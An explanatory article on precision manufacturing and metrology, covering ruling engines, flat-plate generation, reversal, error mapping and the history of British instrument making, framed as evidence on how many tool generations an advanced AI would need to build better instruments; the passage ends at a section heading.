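# Precision manufacturing and metrology as prerequisites for new instruments

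## What precision means and why instruments depend on it

Precision manufacturing means making parts whose dimensions are very close to what their designer intended. Metrology is the science and practice of measurement, including the standards that measurements refer to. Scientific instruments depend on both, because errors in an instrument's parts cause errors in its results. The tools that shape and measure those parts also have parts, which had to be made with earlier, less accurate tools.

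A spectrograph, for example, spreads light into its wavelengths and records them. A powerful one does this with a diffraction grating, a surface with many thousands of equally spaced parallel grooves. According to *The Challenge of the Rule!*, a history of grating-making by Harrison, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), most of what physicists knew in 1950 about the electronic structure of atoms and molecules came from such instruments. A machine called a ruling engine cuts the grating's grooves one at a time with a diamond. Between grooves, it turns a long screw that moves the grating forward by a tiny, fixed amount. Errors in the screw become errors in the groove spacing unless the builder corrects them by some other means.

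Henry Rowland, the American physicist who built the leading ruling engines of the 1880s, wrote in his Encyclopædia Britannica article *Screw* that a lathe could cut a screw a foot long with errors of no more than a thousandth of an inch, or about 25 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). But if the grooves strayed by even a millionth of an inch, about 25 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), with every turn of the screw, the spectrum showed false lines called "ghosts". The two figures describe different kinds of error, so their thousand-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to the gap, but the engine plainly needed a screw more regular than any lathe of the day could cut. Rowland still needed a lathe to cut the initial screw, which he then made more regular by grinding it for two weeks inside a long nut.

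According to the American Institute of Physics, Rowland's gratings were more than ten times larger and more accurate than any before them. Larger gratings are harder to rule accurately because errors too small to matter individually can add up. Harrison explained that the last groove on a wide grating may be the 180,000th, cut a week or two after the first, and that it must still lie within a millionth of an inch of its proper place.

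### Accuracy, repeatability and resolution

People use "precise" in everyday speech to describe several different qualities. Suppose an operator tells a machine five times to move its carriage exactly 100 millimetres, and measures each move with a much better instrument. The carriage travels 100.020, 100.021, 100.019, 100.020 and 100.020 millimetres. The smallest step the machine can make is 0.001 millimetres.

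Accuracy is how close a made or measured dimension is to its intended or true value. Here it is poor, because the carriage overshoots by about 20 µm. Repeatability is how closely the machine returns the same result each time it repeats an operation, whether or not the result is right. All five results fall within 1 µm of 100.020, so the repeatability is twenty times better than the accuracy. Resolution is the smallest step a machine can make or the smallest difference an instrument can show, in this case 1 µm. In his MIT course notes, *Understanding and modeling errors in machines*, Slocum (2000) compares accuracy to telling the truth, repeatability to telling the same story each time, and resolution to the amount of detail in the story.

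A consistent error can be corrected. An operator who knows about the overshoot can aim for 99.980 millimetres and land within about a micrometre of 100. This would not have helped if the five results had been scattered over 20 µm. Builders of ruling engines relied on such corrections. One 20-inch screw originally had errors of up to seven millionths of an inch over its length, too much for a large grating, but Harrison considered them easy to correct because they stayed the same. The operator still needs the better instrument to discover the overshoot, because five nearly identical results give no reason to suspect an error.

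The formal definitions come from the international vocabulary of metrology, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). It treats *measurement accuracy* as a quality without a numerical value and assigns numbers to error instead. When an engineer calls a screw "accurate to 1 µm", they mean that its error is no larger than 1 µm. The vocabulary's entry for *resolution* notes that noise or friction can limit it. For example, a carriage that sticks and then jumps will not move in the 1 µm steps available on its controls.

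### Machine tools, standards and tolerances

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe, that shapes metal or other solid material by guiding a tool along a controlled path. Its precision depends on how well it guides the tool. Slocum points out that the machine's own components must be straight and square, since a tool that follows a bent path will cut a bent surface. On a lathe that cuts screws, the path depends on the lead screw, a long screw whose rotation moves the tool or carriage a set distance per turn, so the lathe copies any faults in the lead screw onto the workpiece. According to Today in Science History, a book by the Frenchman Besson, first published in 1569, illustrates an early lathe of this kind, on which one rope-driven shaft turned both the lead screw and the piece to be cut.

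A lead screw also converts a coarse motion into a fine one. Rowland advised about 20 threads to the inch, so one full turn advances the carriage a twentieth of an inch. To rule 14,000 grooves to the inch, the engine rotates such a screw one seven-hundredth of a turn between grooves.

Traceability is an unbroken chain of comparisons that links a workshop measurement to the definition of the unit. *Metrology in Short* (Morley and Trumpfheller, 2024) describes its levels. A handful of laboratories realise the unit itself, which for the metre means working from the speed of light. National institutes compare their standards with those, calibration laboratories compare theirs with the national ones, and factories check their working standards against the calibration laboratories'. Each standard carries the uncertainty of the one above it and adds some of its own. If each of three comparisons could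 be wrong by up to 0.1 µm, the gauge at the bottom could be wrong by up to 0.3 µm. According to JCGM's entry for *metrological traceability*, a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose, or mistaken.

Some accuracy is lost each time a standard is copied, yet tools have become more accurate over time, so some process must add accuracy. Rowland's grinding did this for the screw, and anyone who claims that one set of tools can produce a better set has to identify such a process.

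Tolerance is how far a dimension may depart from its intended value before the part is unacceptable. It has to be judged against the size of the part, so engineers often divide the tolerance by the size. The National Research Council's *Unit Manufacturing Processes* (1995) lists typical values from the early 1990s. A car door about a metre across had a tolerance of a millimetre, or one part in a thousand. A 100-millimetre engine piston had a tolerance of 7 to 8 µm, or roughly one part in ten thousand. The position of a pattern on a silicon wafer had a tolerance of 0.2 µm over 250 millimetres, or about one part in a million.

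Harrison reported in 1950 that the builders of ruling engines had controlled groove position to one part in seven million, tighter than the chip factories' figure four decades later. The comparison somewhat overstates the engines' achievement, because they ruled one grating at a time over days or weeks and often failed, whereas a chip factory must hold its tolerance on every wafer.

### A scale of sizes

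A tenth of a millimetre is a million times longer than a tenth of a nanometre. Sciencenter's *How Small Is Nano?* (2008), a science museum banner, gives a familiar object for each tenfold step in this range. Machines and machined parts exist at every step.

Lithography, which uses light to print the pattern of a computer chip onto a silicon wafer, requires tolerances at the small end of the range. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The Dutch company ASML builds the printing machines, and its product page, *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, lists a resolution of 8 nm for one of them, here meaning the smallest feature it can print. Chips have many layers, and overlay is how exactly each printed layer lines up with the one below. Intel's acceptance tests of the same machine included an overlay of 0.7 nm, as van Gerven reported in *Intel completes acceptance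 testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (2025). The German firm Carl Zeiss makes the machine's mirrors, which are up to a metre across, in series to within a tenth of a nanometre, according to Zaczek in *The Smaller the BIGGER*.

| Size | Familiar object | Machine or machined part | Source for the machine or part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | Width of a hair | Diameter of an optical fibre (0.125 mm) | National Research Council |
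| 10 µm | Red blood cell | Tolerance of a car engine's piston (7–8 µm) | National Research Council |
| 1 µm | Bacterium | Groove spacing of a large grating (0.85–1.7 µm) | Harrison |
| 100 nm | Virus | Groove error in Rowland's engine before correction (85 nm) | Encyclopædia Britannica |
| 10 nm | Thickness of a cell membrane | Smallest feature an EUV machine prints (8 nm) | ASML |
| 1 nm | Sugar molecule | Overlay of the same machine (0.7 nm) | van Gerven |
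| 0.1 nm | Atom | Precision of an EUV mirror (under 0.1 nm) | Zaczek |

The error permitted in the last row, for a metre-wide mirror, is smaller than a gold atom, which is about a third of a nanometre across according to figures in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Just How Small Is “Nano”?*. According to ZEISS, if the mirror were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about 0.1 millimetres tall.

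Temperature can spoil work over most of this range. If one end of a metre-tall cast-iron column is one degree warmer than the other, the column lengthens by about 5.5 µm, by Slocum's deliberately pessimistic estimate. That would hardly matter for a car door, but it is more than two hundred times a grating's tolerance of a millionth of an inch.

### Manufacturing generations

A manufacturing generation is a set of tools and measuring devices that could only be made with the previous set and that makes the next set possible. The lathe that cut Rowland's screw belongs to one generation, and the ruling engine that used the screw belongs to the next. Measuring devices matter as much as cutting tools. When Zeiss set out to make the mirrors for ASML's newest type of EUV machine, no existing device could check them, so the two companies had to develop one alongside the optics. The measuring device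 weighs 150 tons and works in vacuum chambers about five metres wide, according to Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*.

The number of generations depends on what counts as a new one. The best lithography machines before EUV used 193 nm light. The change to 13.5 nm reduced the smallest printed features from more than 30 nm to 13 nm, according to ASML. A later redesign of the optics reduced them to 8 nm. Counting only changes of light source gives one generation between the 193 nm machines and the EXE:5200B. Counting new optics as well gives two, and counting models gives at least three, because the EXE:5200B had a predecessor with the same type of optics.

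The number of generations across the whole scale also depends on how large a gain counts as one. Going from a tenth of a millimetre to a tenth of a nanometre takes six generations if each is a tenfold gain in accuracy, but twenty if each is a twofold gain. Neither count can be converted to time without knowing how long each generation takes. For *n* generations that must follow one another, the total time is the sum *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ, and defining generations by smaller gains raises *n* but shortens each *t*. A statement that an AI faces "twenty generations" therefore means very little unless it also gives the size and duration of each one.

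The word "needed" in the definition is strict, which further complicates any count. A tool that somebody used in 1880 may just have been the one at hand, and there may have been another way to get the same result. Branching dependencies also complicate the count. A ruling engine needs straight guideways, a good diamond and a steady temperature as well as its screw, and different people can work on these at once. With enough people, the longest single chain determines the minimum time, however many items are on the shorter ones.

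### The question about AI

An advanced AI might design a far better microscope, telescope or chip-making machine than any that exists today. Building it would still require shaping the parts, measuring them and finding out why the first attempt fails, and existing tools may not be accurate enough to make the parts the design calls for. How many generations of manufacturing tools would the AI have to work through before it could build instruments beyond today's, and how long would each generation take?

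The answer depends heavily on what the AI has to begin with, and three starting points need separate treatment:

- **No industry at all.** The AI has raw materials and perhaps hand tools. It must make its own lathes, standards of length and everything after them, although it may know in advance which methods work.
- **Today's industry with full access to its best tools.** The AI can use the most accurate machines and measuring devices in existence, along with the firms that supply them. Only generations that nobody has yet built remain to be counted.
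- **Today's industry without its best tools.** The AI can buy ordinary machine tools, materials and components, but the most advanced equipment is out of reach, perhaps because a government restricts its sale or because the few owners will not share it. The AI must then recreate the missing equipment or find a way around it.

An argument that holds for an AI with no industry can fail for one that can buy modern machine tools, because the two centuries of work behind those tools matter a great deal to the first and hardly at all to the second.

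Some people hold that an AI would have to repeat every step. Others hold that it could skip most of them.

### Kinds of evidence

Engineering theory can show whether a machine can make parts more accurate than its own, and by what processes. It sets limits on what is possible but gives few dates. Historical cases supply the dates, but they also include delays that had nothing to do with engineering and are a poor guide to how long the work itself must take. For example, early makers of ruled gratings guarded their methods closely, and Harrison recounts that the papers of H. J. Grayson, an Australian nurseryman and gifted amateur, were burned within hours of his death.

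Current production shows what the most accurate machines depend on, including suppliers and measuring devices that an outsider might overlook, but not which of those dependencies a cleverer design would remove. Long-run data on accuracy average out the luck of individual inventors to give a typical pace of improvement, but they hide the individual steps. Attempts to repeat the development from a lower starting point are the closest thing to an experiment, because the people involved already know that the goal can be reached and roughly how. Their results help separate the time that discovery took from the time that cutting, grinding and measuring take.

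Trials of AI in workshops and laboratories are the only direct evidence of what it can do with physical equipment, and they go out of date quickly. Forecasts rest on all the other kinds of evidence and on their authors' assumptions about future AI. Forecasts are most useful when they spell out the steps an AI could skip, because readers can then check each step against the engineering and the history.

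## Engineering theory: how a machine can make parts more accurate than its own

Copying loses accuracy, so a part that is more accurate than the tool that cut it must get its accuracy from somewhere else. One source is a test that shows where the part is wrong, as long as the maker can then remove less material than the error that remains. For instance, a fitter who can find the high spots on an iron plate can use a hand scraper, a simple sharp steel blade, to make the plate flatter than a planing machine could.

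### Copying and creating accuracy

A screw-cutting lathe copies the errors in its lead screw and adds others. Charles Vander Woerd, once superintendent of the Waltham Watch Company, patented a machine for cutting the very regular screws that ruling engines need. In the patent he listed the causes of error: temperature changes, faults in the master screw, and springing of both the master and the new screw. Battison (1966), in *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, quotes the list and points out that Vander Woerd never explained how he had made the master. His machine needed a good screw to copy, so the first one had to be made by other means.

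A machine's layout can determine whether it copies its own errors into a part or makes the part more accurate than itself. On a lathe drawn in 1483, the workpiece moves lengthwise past a fixed tool as it turns. The tool cuts every point at the same distance from the axis of rotation, so it produces a true cylinder wherever it is set, provided that the spindle runs true in its bearings. Henry Maudslay's lathe of about 1800, in Battison's words, "can only transfer to the work whatever accuracy is built into it". A slide carries the tool along the work, and if the slide is not parallel to the axis, the work comes out tapered.

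Copying is still the ordinary way to make things. The machine-tool builder Mazak makes its machines on its own standard models, its vice president of manufacturing told *Cutting Tool Engineering* for the article *Exploring mother machines*. But copying alone is still not enough. According to the same magazine's *Added dimensions boost accuracy*, hand scraping is key to keeping a machine accurate throughout its working space, to within a few micrometres for high-precision work.

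### The three-plate method

Many other shapes, including the guideways of lathes and ruling engines, depend on a flat surface. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, recognises only one way to originate such a surface, which is by making three plates together and working on them until each fits the other two.

Joseph Whitworth, the Manchester toolmaker who made the method for making flat plates famous in the 1830s, described it in a passage reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*. He coated one plate thinly with colouring and rubbed another over it. The colour marked the high spots, which he scraped down, and he repeated the process until the two surfaces matched. But two plates can fit each other without being flat if one bulges by exactly as much as the other is hollow, so Whitworth fitted a third plate to both.

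A little algebra shows why this works. Let *a* be the height of plate A's middle above its edges, with a negative value if the plate is hollow, and let *b* and *c* be the same for plates B and C. Two plates placed face to face fit if the bulge of one fills the hollow of the other, so that their heights add up to zero. If all three pairs fit, then

*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0, *c* + *a* = 0.

Since *a* and *c* both equal −*b*, they equal each other. They also add up to zero, so both must be zero, and so must *b*.

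In *Turning and Mechanical Manipulation*, the London toolmaker Holtzapffel turned this into a routine. The fitter works on two plates equally until they match, fits the third to one of them, and then checks the third against the other. The table works through the routine with invented starting values.

| Step | A (µm) | B (µm) | C (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +8 | +2 | +5 |
| Work A and B equally until they fit | +3 | −3 | +5 |
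| Fit C to A | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| Work B and C equally until they fit | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In practice, fitters do not divide the work exactly in half. If B gets 60 per cent of the correction in the fourth row and C gets 40 per cent, they end at +0.6 and −0.6 µm. They are still five times flatter than before, and the next round improves them again. Holtzapffel expected several rounds, with growing care towards the end. He advised the maker to keep one finished plate as a standard, because copying a good plate is much easier than making three from scratch.

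He also explained how to start with very little. A joiner planes three strips of mahogany and compares them in pairs against the light, and after three or four rounds they are as straight as the tools allow. The strips then guide the filing of three steel straight-edges. Once the wood is too coarse to test the steel, the steel edges are compared with one another. A steel straight-edge then guides the early work on the iron plates. None of this needs a machine tool, so an AI that started with no industry could have flat reference plates long before it had a good lathe, once it could cast iron and make files.

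The algebra above covers plates that are evenly domed or hollow. A twisted plate, with two opposite corners high and the other two low, can still pass the test. Ash demonstrates this in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* with three square sheets of paper. On each sheet, the top-left and bottom-right corners are marked H for high and the other two L for low. When two sheets are laid side by side and one is folded over the other, like closing a book, every H lands on an L. The twisted surfaces therefore fit in all three pairs. If one sheet is given a quarter turn before the fold, every H lands on an H, which exposes the twist.

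A twisted plate has height *txy* at a point *x* across and *y* up from its centre, where *t* is the amount of twist. Folding one plate over onto the other reverses the sign of *x*, so plates A and B fit if *t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub> = 0, which is true of any two equally twisted plates. With one plate turned through 90 degrees, they fit if *t*<sub>A</sub> + *t*<sub>B</sub> = 0. Both conditions hold only if neither plate is twisted.

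A more complicated shape can survive the quarter turn, although Ash looked for one and came to believe that none exists. A surface of height *xy*(*x*² − *y*²) has four high and four low regions around its centre and is unchanged by a quarter turn, so three such plates fit one another in all of Ash's positions. Sliding one plate sideways spoils that fit, whereas two twisted plates tilt a little and stay in contact. A fitter who both turns and slides the plates will therefore catch either fault.

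The test limits how flat the plates can be, because a fitter cannot scrape away an error too small to show in the raddle, the red colouring. *The testing of plane surfaces* calls the finished plates truly plane only "within the limits of the 'raddle' process". Even so, they were a large improvement. Maudslay could machine surfaces true to a thousandth of an inch (25 µm), and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter, by the Linda Hall Library's round figure.

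### Averaging over many contacts

When many similar features act together, their individual errors partly cancel. If the errors are random and independent, the error of the average falls by a factor of the square root of the number of features, a rule that Slocum borrows from the averaging of repeated readings. A nut that bears on 100 threads of a screw should move about ten times more regularly than a nut that bears on one. Rowland ground his screw in a long nut partly for this reason. Averaging does not remove errors that the threads share. If the pitch drifts slowly along the whole screw, neighbouring threads are all wrong in the same direction and the nut follows them.

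Toothed couplings use the same principle for angles. A coupling consists of two rings with teeth on their facing sides, and a machine presses them together hard enough to bend the teeth slightly, so that all of them touch. To turn a workpiece through an exact angle, the operator separates the rings, turns one by a whole number of teeth and presses them together again. *Precision division plates*, a discussion on a model engineers' forum, describes a table made by the American firm Moore whose 1,440 teeth give steps of a quarter of a degree.

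A full ring can do better than the square-root rule. The same teeth are in contact at every setting, so their average error is the same each time and cancels out of the angle between two settings. The remaining error comes from teeth that press unevenly. The teeth must flex slightly, however. Slocum warns that if two stiff parts are guided along different paths, they force each other out of line and wear faster.

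### Reversal

Anyone who checks a machine slide against a straight bar sees the errors of both mixed together. Reversal separates them without a better bar. Slocum (1994), in *Mapping geometric and thermal errors in a turning center*, describes how the engineer Alkan Donmez did this on a computer-controlled lathe in the 1980s. Donmez mounted a test bar in the spindle and moved the carriage along it with a distance probe. At each position *z* the probe showed the bar's error *a*(*z*) minus the carriage's error *s*(*z*). He then rotated the bar by half a turn and measured the same side of it with a probe on the opposite side of the spindle, which reversed the sign of the carriage's error:

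*m*₁ = *a* − *s*, *m*₂ = *a* + *s*, and therefore *s* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁)/2 and *a* = (*m*₁ + *m*₂)/2.

If the readings at some point are 5 and 9 µm, the carriage is out by 2 µm there and the bar by 7 µm. The raw readings on the lathe reached hundreds of millionths of an inch, but the carriage's error was no more than about 30 millionths, or 0.8 µm. The method works only if the carriage repeats its path and the bar keeps its shape between the two runs.

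Reversal also works for other shapes. *On Characterizing Measuring Machine Geometry* (Hocken and Borchardt, 1979) uses it to find how far a measuring machine's two axes are from square. A plate marked with a grid is measured, turned 90 degrees and measured again. The plate's own squareness error changes sign when it turns and the machine's does not, so the average of the two results gives the machine's error alone. The University of Arizona's *Absolute Measurements* (2016) applies reversal to a polished sphere, using two measurements half a turn apart and one at the focus of the test beam. In a single ordinary measurement, the sphere seemed to depart from its ideal shape by 0.121 of a wavelength from highest point to lowest. Removing the instrument's errors reduced this to 0.081, so about a third of the apparent error came from the instrument.

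The three-plate method also has a version that requires no scraping. The US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) could calibrate three optical flats, which are very flat glass discs, without knowing the shape of any of them (Reeve, *The Calibration of an Optical Flat by Interferometric Comparison*). Light waves show the gap between two flats, which gives the sum of their errors. If the sums are 30 nm for A and B, 50 nm for A and C, and 40 nm for B and C, then A's error is (30 + 50 − 40)/2 = 20 nm, B's is 10 nm and C's is 30 nm. However, NBS compared most customers' flats directly with a master flat. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys many such ways to measure accurately without a calibrated reference, along with their limits.

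### Measuring an error and cancelling it

An engineer can measure a consistent error once and correct for it from then on, instead of removing it from the metal. Early builders did this mechanically, an idea that goes back at least to Maudslay's correcting lever. A typical device uses a cam, a strip whose edge is filed to the shape of the measured error. A lever rides along the edge and turns the nut of the lead screw slightly forward or back wherever the screw is wrong. Each cam suits one screw and corrects one kind of error.

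Computers made it practical to correct many errors at once. In the early 1970s NBS tried this on a coordinate measuring machine, which moves a probe in three dimensions to locate points on a part. *Three Dimensional Metrology*, a retrospective by the bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why the team chose one of the best machines available, the Moore M5Z. The M5Z returned to the same place within about 25 nm in its two horizontal directions. Less accurate machines had more room for improvement, but most also had large random errors that no correction table could remove.

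A slide that should move in a straight line can go wrong in six ways. It can travel the wrong distance, stray sideways or up and down, or rotate about any of three axes. The team measured these errors for the M5Z at every point of a 5 cm grid throughout its working space, since nobody knew how much the machine bent as it moved. Its lead screw was among the most accurate in the world, but the machine repeated its movements more precisely than the screw measured them. The team therefore kept the screw only to drive the motion and added laser interferometers to measure it. No manufacturer yet sold a computer-controlled measuring machine, so NBS built the control system itself.

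Industry adopted error maps within a few years, and nearly all coordinate measuring machines now have them. NIST explains that the reason is economic, since a builder who once needed slides that were both straight and repeatable now needs only repeatable ones. In *Error Compensation of Coordinate Measuring Machines*, Zhang, Veale and colleagues (1985) describe how they made a commercial machine ten times more accurate with software alone. The machine's limited repeatability prevented any further gain.

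Slocum also gives a factor of about ten as the usual limit for machines with mechanical contact. In Donmez's cutting tests on a lathe, the gains were uneven. Corrections reduced errors in the diameter of finished parts by factors of 2 to 15, for example from 57 µm to 4 µm, and errors in length by factors of 4 to 21. The largest gains came as the machine warmed up, because heat was causing most of the error by then. Squareness hardly improved, and in one test it became more than four times worse.

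The Large Optics Diamond Turning Machine, a lathe at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a clear example of a machine that makes parts more accurate than its own. Since the early 1980s it has cut mirrors up to 1.6 metres across with a typical error of 28 nm. According to Hale's *Principles and Techniques for Designing Precision Machines* (1999), the lathe had to be more accurate than anyone could then make its parts. Its designers measured the errors of its straight-edges and stored them in the control computer. They also mounted the measuring instruments on a separate frame that carries none of the cutting load, so the main frame can bend by several micrometres without spoiling the mirror.

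### Error budgets

An error budget is a list of everything that could put the tool in the wrong place, with an estimate of the size of each error and a check that the total is acceptable. The Livermore team pioneered its use for predicting the accuracy of machine tools, and Hale reports that the team also used it to decide where to focus its effort.

Slocum (2017), in *Precision Machine Deterministic Design Process for a New Machine*, gives the example of a customer who wants an arm with a reach of 1.5 metres whose tip is never more than 0.1 mm out of place. Slocum allows twice as much error from shape as from heat or from load. If all three errors could be at their worst in the same direction at once, the allowances must add up to 0.1 mm, with 0.050 mm for shape and 0.025 mm for each of the others. Independent errors rarely coincide, so engineers often combine them as the square root of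 the sum of their squares, √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + *e*₃²). The allowances then rise to 0.082, 0.041 and 0.041 mm. Slocum takes the average of the two methods as the expected case.

An aluminium arm of that length sags by about 0.45 mm under its own weight, more than four times the whole error budget. But the sag is very repeatable, so the control system can calculate it for each position and aim that much higher.

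A budget also shows which errors matter. If a slide tilts by ten millionths of a radian, a tool half a metre away from it moves sideways by 5 µm, because the sideways error is the distance times the angle. The same tilt shortens the tool's reach by only half the distance times the square of the angle, or 0.025 nm. Designers therefore try to measure a movement as close as possible to where the tool cuts.

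### What limits the gain

Errors caused by heat are hard to correct because they keep changing. A machine's shape depends on its present temperature and on how long and how fast it has been running. Slocum found that even with a thermometer on the spindle bearing, an engineer could predict how much a lathe's spindle would lengthen only to within 10 to 20 µm. The alternative is to keep the temperature steady. The Livermore lathe's cooling water stays within a thousandth of a degree Fahrenheit of its set value, and the air around the machine within a hundredth, as long as no people are in the enclosure.

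Vibration moves the tool too quickly for an error map to help, so the Livermore designers worked on its sources. They let the cooling water flow down from a tank instead of pumping it through the machine, and stood the lathe on air springs. Bending can be corrected if the load is always the same, but a measuring bar bends differently depending on how it is supported. *On the Error in Standards of Linear Measure*, a paper in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, traced an error in the length of a standard bar to this cause. Raising the middle of the bar stretched its upper surface and moved the marks on it apart.

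Wear eventually makes every correction out of date. Holtzapffel told fitters to use the whole plate, not just its centre, so that it would wear evenly. Hale notes that the stored errors of the Livermore lathe's straight-edges had to stay accurate to within nanometres for days, months or perhaps years.

Workshops must measure an error before they can correct it, and many measure less accurately than they think. Caskey, Phillips and Borchardt of NIST had the users of 41 coordinate measuring machines measure the same 24 cm plate of steel balls. Most results were within 5 µm of the correct positions, but some were off by more than 20 µm. More than three-quarters of the participants misjudged their own error for at least one ball. An AI restricted to ordinary industrial equipment would have to check that equipment by methods such as reversal before relying on it.

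### How many improvements make a factor of a million

Going from an accuracy of 0.1 millimetre to 0.1 nanometre is a millionfold improvement. If each generation of machines is *g* times more accurate than the one before, *n* generations improve accuracy by a factor of *gⁿ*, so the number needed is *n* = log(1,000,000)/log(*g*).

| Gain per generation | Generations for a factor of a million |
|---|---|
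| 2 times | 20 |
| 3 times | 13 (12.6 before rounding up) |
| 10 times | 6 |
| 100 times | 3 |

A tenfold gain is a reasonable guess for a generation that consists of mapping a good machine's errors, and Whitworth's plates suggest that a hundredfold gain is possible when a new method replaces a poor one. But the formula assumes that every generation can repeat the last, which the methods do not allow. Suppose a machine has a repeatable error of 9 µm and a random error of 1 µm. A perfect error map reduces the total error from 10 µm to 1 µm, but a second map achieves nothing because only the random error is left. The next gain has to come from better bearings, steadier temperature or finer measurement, each of which takes different work and a different amount of time.

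The formula also assumes that each generation depends on the one just before it. But the M5Z's interferometers measured distance in wavelengths of light, which are the same for everybody, so its accuracy no longer depended on the succession of earlier screws that led to its lead screw. Somebody who could build a laser and its optics would not have to make those screws first. However, a machine needs flat, straight, square and round parts as well as a good scale, and improving one of these does not improve the others. The Livermore lathe combined several of the methods, so it is hard to say how many generations it represents.

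The steps also differ in difficulty. A fitter can get from 0.1 mm to 10 µm by filing the part and checking for gaps where light shows through. From 1 nm to 0.1 nm, the error shrinks from the width of a few atoms to less than the width of one, so the maker can no longer just remove material from the high spots. At that scale a surface can be correct only on average, over areas that contain a great many atoms.

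## Historical case: screws, dividing engines and lathes, 1760 to 1860

Between 1760 and 1860, British makers of ships' instruments, steam engines and machine tools worked out many of these methods by trial and error. Navigation created much of the early demand. Sailors use a sextant to measure the height of the sun or a star above the horizon, and an error of one arc minute, a sixtieth of a degree, can shift the ship's calculated position by a nautical mile. Navigators therefore needed sextants with evenly divided scales, at a price ordinary navigators could afford.

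### Ramsden's dividing engine

Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument maker, began work on a machine for dividing scales in 1760. His second and better engine has a horizontal wheel of bell metal, 45 inches (1.14 metres) across, with 2,160 teeth around its rim. A short screw, or worm, engages the teeth and moves the wheel by one tooth per turn, so six turns move it by one degree. The operator fixes a blank sextant to the wheel, presses a treadle that turns the worm by a set amount, draws a line with a sharp point and presses the treadle again. According to *Jesse Ramsden* (Grace's Guide), the engine could divide a sextant in about half an hour.

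Ramsden had no accurate toothed wheel to copy, so he had to space the teeth evenly himself. *Ramsden's Machine*, an encyclopedia article of 1797, reprints his account. He first divided a circle on the wheel by hand into five parts, divided each of those into three, and then halved the results four times. This gave 240 spaces, each nine teeth long. He did not entirely trust his division by five and three, so he drew a second circle, divided it by halving alone, and could see no difference.

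Ramsden cut the teeth by pressing a screw, whose notched threads worked like a saw, against the rim. After every nine turns he released the screw and set the wheel to the next hand-made mark, so that errors could not build up over more than nine teeth. If the rim was too large for the screw by one whole tooth, or 10 arc minutes, the error spread over 240 marks would be only 2.5 arc seconds at each (an arc second is a sixtieth of an arc minute). Ramsden went round three times in this way, then left the screw engaged and ran the wheel round about 300 times more. The screw touched several teeth at once, so the remaining differences averaged out.

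A circle is easier to divide than a straight line because it closes on itself. The 240 spaces must add up to exactly one turn, whatever the size of the wheel, so Ramsden needed no standard of length to check them.

Ramsden's first dividing engine, finished in about 1766, had errors of up to three arc seconds. His second, completed in 1774, had a claimed error of less than one arc second, which is about 2.8 µm at the rim of its 45-inch wheel. According to Grace's Guide, he appears to have shaped the wheel on a wooden lathe with hand-held tools.

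Ramsden built a separate lathe to cut the worm. On it, a guide screw pulled a cutter along a triangular steel bar while gears turned the blank. He measured the finished wheel and found that the worm needed a thread about one part in a hundred coarser than the guide screw's, as he explained in *Description of an Engine for Dividing Mathematical Instruments* (1777). He therefore put a gear of 198 teeth on the guide screw and one of 200 on the blank. For each turn of the blank, the guide screw made 200/198, or 1.0101, turns and moved the cutter about 1 per cent further than equal gears would have.

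Grace's Guide describes this 1 per cent as a pitch error in the lead screw, but Ramsden himself describes it as a mismatch between a screw and a wheel. Gears can correct either one, because the discrepancy is the same all along the screw. They could not have removed a slow drift in pitch (an error of run) or an error that repeated with every turn. Ramsden begins his description with the guide screw already made and does not explain where it came from.

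Ramsden wanted a more accurate screw for straight scales, so he built a second lathe that needed no guide screw. A worm turned a large wheel, and a thin steel band wound onto the wheel's hub and pulled the cutter along. Ramsden marked two dots five inches apart on the tool slide and watched them pass under a microscope. He then reduced the hub little by little until 600 turns of the worm moved the slide exactly five inches.

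The Commissioners of Longitude, the official body that rewarded improvements in navigation, paid Ramsden £615, of which £300 was a reward for the invention and £315 bought the engine for public use. In return, he gave them a full description with drawings, agreed to teach up to ten other instrument makers over two years, and undertook to divide other makers' sextants for six shillings each. John Troughton, another London maker, had built an engine of this kind by 1778, but according to Grace's Guide, very few craftsmen had the skill, patience and materials to repeat Ramsden's work from his instructions. Kelvin and Hughes was still using a Ramsden-type engine in the 1950s.

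### Watt's cylinders and Wilkinson's boring mill

Builders of steam engines worked to much coarser limits. James Watt thought of the separate condenser, his major improvement to the steam engine, in 1765, but could not get a cylinder round enough for the piston to seal. Roe's *English and American Tool Builders* (1916) reports that one 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in another, an error of about one part in fifty. Watt packed the gaps with cork, oiled rags and old hats, but steam still escaped. The engineer John Smeaton examined the engine and reported that "neither the tools nor the workmen existed" to make it precisely enough.

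Smeaton had designed a boring machine in 1769. Its cutting head sat on the end of a long, light bar supported only at the other end, so the head followed any crookedness in the casting. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson made the bar heavier, passed it through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. The bar guided the head as it slid along, so the hole came out straight even if the casting was not. In 1776 Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was nowhere wrong by the thickness of an old shilling. If that was about a millimetre, the error had fallen to less than a thousandth of the diameter.

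Watt's steam engine is the clearest case in the period of an invention that had to wait for a better machine tool, Wilkinson's boring mill. The mill needed a stout bar and a second bearing, which any large ironworks could have supplied in 1765. It did not depend on a more accurate screw or a finer measuring instrument. Nobody had yet thought of the design, and someone who had could have saved Watt most of the wait.

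In the 1780s, Watt invented his "parallel motion", a set of hinged rods that guides an engine's piston rod along a nearly straight line. According to Roe, he did this because nobody could yet machine straight metal guides accurately. Later engines used such guides, but the planing machines needed to make them accurately did not appear until some thirty years after Watt's invention. The hinges needed only round pins and holes, which his workmen could make.

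### Maudslay's lathe

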